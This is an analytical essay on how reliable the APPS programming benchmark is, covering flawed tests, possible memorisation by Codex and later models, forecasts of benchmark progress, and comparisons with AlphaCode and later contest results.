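The APPS tests can also reject correct programs, which makes scores too low. Some problems have several valid answers, and a grader needs a special checking program to accept them all. Wang and colleagues list APPS among the datasets without such checkers, so a correct program can fail because it prints a different valid answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, because they come from sites with many users. Nobody seems to have measured how often correct programs from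 Codex were rejected this way.

Even the improved tests let mistakes through. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found about 6,000 submissions in CodeContests+ on which the test verdict and the true label disagreed. They argue that adding more tests isn't enough, and that a good test has to target the flaw in a particular program. Their system, also built on a language model, reads a submission, looks for a weak point and writes an input to exploit it, much as Codeforces competitors "hack" each other's solutions. Expert programmers checked 600 of these tests, and all were valid and made the target program fail.

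### Solutions in the training data

Better tests can't detect memorised solutions, because those programs are correct. Codex had many opportunities to memorise some, since APPS includes Codeforces problems and OpenAI knew of public repositories with solutions to them.

GPT-Neo had a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contest solutions from the GitHub data they used to train GPT-2, but nobody had done this for GPT-Neo, so some of its lead over the larger GPT-2 model could come from solutions it had already seen.

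In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues (2022) tested Codex directly for memorisation on 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, one of the seven sites that supplied problems for APPS. They used code-davinci-001, the larger of the two Codex models OpenAI then offered to outside users. It descended from the research model that had been scored on APPS, so the results are only indirect evidence about those scores.

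Codex solved 111 of the 115 problems at the first attempt when given the full problem. The team then removed the description of the input and output format from 100 problems. A solver can't work out the format from the rest of the problem, but Codex's program still matched the original in 84 cases.

In the next test, Codex received only the first sentence of each of 88 problems, chosen because that sentence didn't state the task. For example, given only that a Dr John Wesley has a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names, Codex wrote a program that calculates the average mark, which was the task in the missing text. It produced complete, correct solutions to 33 of the 88 problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before.

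Finally, the team changed the task in 20 problems, for example by asking for the product of some numbers instead of the sum. Codex failed 17 of these variants, often by solving the original problem. Memorisation could explain this, but a model might also fall back on a common program without having seen that exact exercise. Karmakar and colleagues found something similar on one of the hand-written HumanEval tasks, which Codex was less likely to have seen. Codex could write the logical operation XOR, which the original task asked for, but failed when they asked for NAND or XNOR.

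HackerRank's exercises mostly test knowledge of Python, and many people post their answers online. Codex scored almost perfectly on them, whereas single attempts at the competition problems in APPS almost always failed. The two sets may differ just as much in how many of their solutions were memorised.

### Does falling accuracy rule out memorisation?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain all of their models' performance, because scores fall as problems get harder. They reason that a model which only recited solutions should do equally well at every level of difficulty.

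A model that relied entirely on memory could also do worse on harder problems, because solutions to easy problems are probably more common in the training data and easier to reproduce. More people solve easy problems, so GitHub is likely to hold more copies of the answers. The answers are also shorter, so a model has fewer chances to make a mistake when reproducing them. Competitors often solve hard problems in C++ for speed, and C++ solutions are less help to a model that has to write Python.

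The number of passing programs is better evidence about memorisation. OpenAI generated about a million programs for the 1,000 competition problems, and about 0.02% of them passed, which is roughly 200 programs and fewer than 250 allowing for rounding. Even if every pass had been on the same problem, Codex would have solved it in fewer than a quarter of its 1,000 attempts. Across the 32 problems it solved, Codex averaged about six passes per 1,000 attempts. A model that knew a solution by heart would probably produce it more often than that. Codex may still have remembered parts of solutions, or methods it had seen in other languages.

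Memorisation can only raise a score, so GPT-Neo's zero on competition problems cannot be inflated, whatever its training data contained. If memorisation affected Codex's low scores, it made them too high.

The risk of memorisation is greater for later models, because some developers have trained on APPS itself. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied eight open code models, including StarCoder, whose training data included APPS. They made small changes to each prompt that a person would ignore, and measured a model's sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. A model that has memorised an answer should be more sensitive to such changes. StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS reached 0.8, among the highest values in the study, but Djiré and colleagues caution that a model can also be sensitive because it never learned the underlying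 method.

### A new Codeforces round

The simplest way to avoid memorised solutions is to test on problems newer than the model. Codeforces Round 739 took place on 18 August 2021, after OpenAI had released the version of Codex then available to outside users. The round was one of the site's easier contests, with seven problems for competitors rated up to 1600 (MrPaul_TUser, 2021, *Codeforces Round #739 (Div. 3)*).

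A Codeforces user with access to Codex posted results for the first two problems. The statement of problem A largely describes the program to write. The user tidied up the statement and gave it to Codex. The first C++ program Codex wrote failed on the second test, but its second program passed. The user had also changed "end in the digit 3" to "have the last digit 3", because Codex kept treating the original phrase as "contain the digit 3".

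Problem B takes some thought, and the user saw no hope of Codex solving it from the statement alone. When given the editorial (the organisers' explanation of how to solve the problem), Codex wrote a working program on the first try.

The trial shows that Codex could solve at least one new contest problem, so it wasn't limited to copying old answers. Problem B suggests that it could turn a method into code more easily than it could find one. But two problems are too few to estimate a solve rate, especially when a person rewrote the prompt after seeing what went wrong. The user reported no results for the other five problems. A proper measurement would need every problem from several rounds, with the prompts and the number of submissions fixed in advance.

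### The OpenAI Codex Challenge

Six days before that round, OpenAI held a public race to solve five short Python tasks with Codex's help. Codex also took part on its own and came 96th. About 830 entrants, including Codex, solved all five tasks. The software company Serokell put the total number of participants at "a couple of thousands".

The tasks were much easier than competition problems. One entrant's account, *Open AI Codex Challenge* (2021), covers all five:

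- find the number of days between the earliest and latest dates in a table
- count the lines to add and delete to turn one text into another
- decode a compressed message, given the tree of codes used to compress it
- list everything that a piece of Python code imports
- solve a puzzle by trying permutations

Several of these rely mostly on standard Python libraries. The entrant also thought the solutions to the decoding task would be too slow for the practice site LeetCode, so the challenge's tests were apparently less strict about speed than a contest's.

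The Codex Challenge ranking is a poor guide to skill. Serokell's team wrote in Data Science Central's *Open AI Codex Challenge Seen By the Participants* that the leaderboard ranked people by the time of day they finished, not by how long they took, so anyone who started late ranked low. The servers were also overloaded, and Smitop, in *How good is Codex?*, attributed a 75th-place finish mostly to working out when to reload the page.

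Codex's own entry is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI didn't reveal how it worked. Codex could have reached its 96th place either by solving each task at the first attempt or by generating many programs and submitting them until one passed.

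## Forecasts from the 2021 scores, and later results on the same problems

### The 80% question

On 18 June 2021, a question about APPS opened on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. The best published score on competition problems was still GPT-Neo's zero. *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level…* (2021) requires strict accuracy above 80% on the competition tier, with one attempt per problem. The question's author was encouraged that GPT-Neo passed nearly 20% of test cases on introductory problems, although it fully solved only 5.5% of those problems with five attempts at each.

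In March 2025 the median forecast from 139 people was 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from 2025 to 2029. The Metaculus median was 5 April 2027 in July, and 26 May 2027 in October, when it appeared in a list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024* (2024). (Forecasters gave that event a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.)

By October the lower quartile was 27 September 2025, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Only two forecasters had joined since March. Few people were probably still updating their forecasts, so the 2027 median is weak evidence of what informed people expected at that point. The question was due to close in June 2081.

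In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* used the same threshold in a bet about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached before 2026. To reach the APPS milestone, a model that hadn't trained on test examples had to solve more than 80% of the competition problems, passing every test with its first program for each. One person who took the other side of the bet thought APPS was among the likelier milestones.

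Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Barnett gave up early because he expected to lose, although published scores on APPS were still far below 80%.

### Yearly forecasts for introductory problems

A second series covered the easiest tier. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark…* (2022) opened on 20 August 2022 and collected separate forecasts for each year from 2022 to 2025. The question for one year resolved at 7.08% and the question for another at 54.5%.

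Both numbers match results listed in *CodeChain* (2023), a paper on having language models revise their own programs. CodeRL+CodeT5, a fine-tuned model from 2022, scored 7.08%, and CodeChain itself, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, scored 54.5% in October 2023.

| Year | Forecasters | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 6.5–19.5% | 11.9% | 7.08% |
| 2023 | 7 | 32.9–54.6% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

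The Metaculus median was too high for 2022 and too low for 2023, but both results fell just inside the middle half of the forecast. With six or seven forecasters, this is weak evidence about their skill.

The jump between the two years is partly due to which systems were counted. The 7.08% is for CodeRL+CodeT5, which has only 770 million parameters. *CodeChain* also lists 29.3% for code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI Codex model. If that score was public by the end of 2022, the 7.08% was well below the state of the art.

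The 54.5% also took more than a single attempt. GPT-3.5 first wrote 20 programs per problem. The CodeChain software then grouped similar functions from those programs and put a typical one from each group in the prompt for the next 20 programs. There were up to five such rounds of revision. The score is the average share of correct programs in the chosen round. Without CodeChain, GPT-3.5 scored 48.0%.

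The series closed in September 2025. In June 2026 it was still waiting for a final resolution that had been due the previous December.

### What Codeforces users expected

The Codeforces user who tried Codex on Round 739 expected a much stronger solver by about 2026, once researchers had combined language models with methods that search for proofs. When a reader asked for reasons, the user admitted that the date was more of a "hot take" than a well-founded prediction.

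Other readers were more doubtful. One found it implausible that Codex could solve even a Div. 2 B, the second problem in a round for mid-rated competitors, because they thought it had only learned to reproduce existing code with small changes. Another thought that consistently solving Div. 2 D problems would be about as hard as building a general intelligence.

Someone in the discussion also proposed a €10 bet on whether a model in 2026 would solve at least 20% of Div. 1 A problems, the easiest ones in rounds for stronger competitors. The model would get only the statement and the examples, with three submissions per problem.

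AlphaCode proved the sceptics wrong within months. In DeepMind's simulations of contests from December 2021, it solved a problem rated 1800, well above the usual level of a Div. 2 B (Backspace, the problem with the two strings, is rated 1500). It generated very large numbers of programs and filtered them, without using proof search. Li and colleagues also found that copying whole solutions from the training data would not have solved any of their validation problems.

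### AlphaCode and Codex on APPS

APPS is the only set of contest problems with published scores for both AlphaCode and the 2021 Codex. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode on the APPS training problems and used the same limit as OpenAI, three seconds per test. In the results below, each system filtered its programs with the example tests and could submit up to five per problem.

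| Model | Samples per problem | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | 1,000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode 1B | 1,000 | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
| AlphaCode 1B | 10,000 | 18.18% | 8.21% | 6.65% |
| AlphaCode 1B | 50,000 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

With the same number of samples per problem, AlphaCode solved about 50% more competition problems than Codex, although it had less than a tenth of the parameters. It did worse on introductory problems, even with 50,000 samples per problem.

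AlphaCode did better on the harder problems despite being the smaller model, so model size can't explain its lead. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned Codex on APPS, and Li and colleagues found that models trained only on GitHub code solve very few contest problems. A stripped-down AlphaCode model performed about as well as Codex, which suggests that DeepMind didn't start from a much better code model.

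The models also differed in pretraining, since Codex was trained further on Python alone, while AlphaCode was pretrained on code in twelve languages. In DeepMind's tests on CodeContests, pretraining on all twelve languages rather than Python alone raised the solve rate from 5.8% to 12.4% with 1,000 samples. The APPS comparison can't separate this effect from that of fine-tuning.

The effect of sampling is easier to isolate, because only the number of samples changes between the three AlphaCode rows. Taking 50 times as many samples multiplied the competition score by 1.7. Some of that gain may be false positives, since DeepMind audited passing APPS programs from the 1-billion-parameter model and found that 60% were wrong.

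The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from CodeContests, where DeepMind fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same problems. With 1,000 samples and ten submissions, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of validation problems and the 9-billion-parameter model solved 16.9%. The smaller model reached 17.3% with 10,000 samples, so an eightfold increase in size raised the solve rate about as much as a tenfold increase in sampling. The 41-billion-parameter model also solved 16.9% with 1,000 samples, but DeepMind had stopped its training early.

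Li and colleagues also give APPS scores for AlphaCode without filtering: 17.67% on introductory problems, 5.24% on interview problems and 7.06% on competition problems. Their table lists these as five-attempt scores, which is almost certainly a mistake, because five unfiltered programs would then have done much better on competition problems than five that had passed the example tests (7.06% against 4.58%). For Codex, filtering raised the five-attempt score from 0.09% to 3.08%.

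If the true number was 1,000, the introductory and competition scores would make sense, but the interview score still wouldn't. Submitting all 1,000 programs can't solve fewer problems than submitting five of them, yet the interview score of 5.24% is below the filtered score of 5.63%. The row's higher score on competition than on interview problems is therefore poor evidence about the difficulty of the tiers.

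### Why AlphaCode's headline scores don't extend the Codex line

AlphaCode is better known for its average ranking in the top 54.3% on Codeforces and its solve rate of 34.2% on CodeContests. Li and colleagues contrast the CodeContests rate with earlier solve rates of around 1–5% on other datasets. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

AlphaCode's average ranking of 54.3% means that, on average, 54.3% of participants did better than it in ten contests, so a lower number is better. Its ranking in individual contests ranged from 20.9% to 73.9%. The ranking also depends on the comparison group. AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger competitors enter more often, which would make the typical contest harder. Converting Codex's 3.23% into a ranking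 would require submitting its programs to the same contests.

The 34.2% is a solve rate, like the Codex figures, but DeepMind measured it under very different conditions. Its 41-billion-parameter model generated a million programs for each of the 117 recent Codeforces problems in the validation set. The system then filtered the programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted up to ten per problem. CodeContests also has about ten times as many tests per problem as APPS. With 100,000 samples per problem, the same system solved 31.8% of the validation set and 29.6% of the separate test set.

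With 10,000 samples, the smaller AlphaCode model solved 6.65% of APPS competition problems and 17.3% of CodeContests validation problems. A chart that joined these scores would show a 2.6-fold improvement, even though neither the model size nor the number of samples increased. The change of problems explains only part of the difference, because the CodeContests run also allowed ten submissions instead of five and used training techniques that DeepMind couldn't apply to APPS.

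### How the starting value changes the trend

Even a trend based only on APPS depends heavily on which Codex score comes first. In October 2023, 27 months after the Codex paper, GPT-3.5 with CodeChain scored 12.38% on competition problems. If s₀ is the starting score and s₁ the later one, the implied doubling time in months is

$$\frac{27}{\log_2(s_1/s_0)}$$

The two usual starting points give very different results.

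| Codex score used as the start | Growth to 12.38% | Doubling time | Date of reaching 80% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (one attempt) | 619 times | 2.9 months | mid-2024 |
| 3.23% (1,000 attempts) | 3.8 times | 14 months | end of 2026 |

Neither date is a sound forecast, since a percentage can't keep doubling as it approaches 100. The first row is also sensitive to rounding. The growth would be 825 times if the true starting score were 0.015%, and 495 times if it were 0.025%.

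A fairer comparison uses similar methods at both ends. With single attempts and no revision, the competition score rose from 0.02% for Codex to 5.42% for GPT-3.5, or about 270 times. With one submission after filtering, it rose from 3.04% to 9.46%, or about three times. (The filtering wasn't identical, because the GPT-3.5 run also used tests that a model had written.)

The two growth rates are compatible because Codex could already solve a few per cent of competition problems, though it usually needed hundreds of attempts. A later model that solved the same problems reliably would have a much higher single-attempt score but almost the same filtered score.

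### Later scores on APPS

The highest competition score in *CodeChain* is 23.3%, for GPT-4 with CodeChain, but it comes from a sample of 20 APPS problems, only three of them from the competition tier. With 20 programs per problem, that score corresponds to 14 correct programs out of 60, compared with eight (13.3%) for GPT-4 alone. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) repeat the 23.3% in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* without mentioning the small sample. The 12.38% for GPT-3.5 is a much more reliable measurement.

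The newest scores by tier come from *SEMAG* (2026), which tests several ways of organising a model's work on a problem, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On competition problems, GPT-4o scored 13% when it answered directly, 32.6% with SEMAG and 34.8% with a rival method, LPW. These percentages match 6, 15 and 16 problems out of 46, so the sample was probably small here too, and LPW's lead over SEMAG may be one problem.

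Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, but it covers all three tiers together. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs and to write tests that expose mistakes in them. It solved 46.67% of 300 APPS problems with up to 20 model calls per problem, while the original model solved 19.67% in one attempt.

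All of these scores are well below the 80% in the Metaculus question, but they come from small or older models. Nobody seems to have published a competition-tier score for the strongest models of 2026, which developers and evaluators test on newer problems. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100% on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a Nemotron system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 olympiad under the contestants' time and submission limits, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

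At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission. The best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025). At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).
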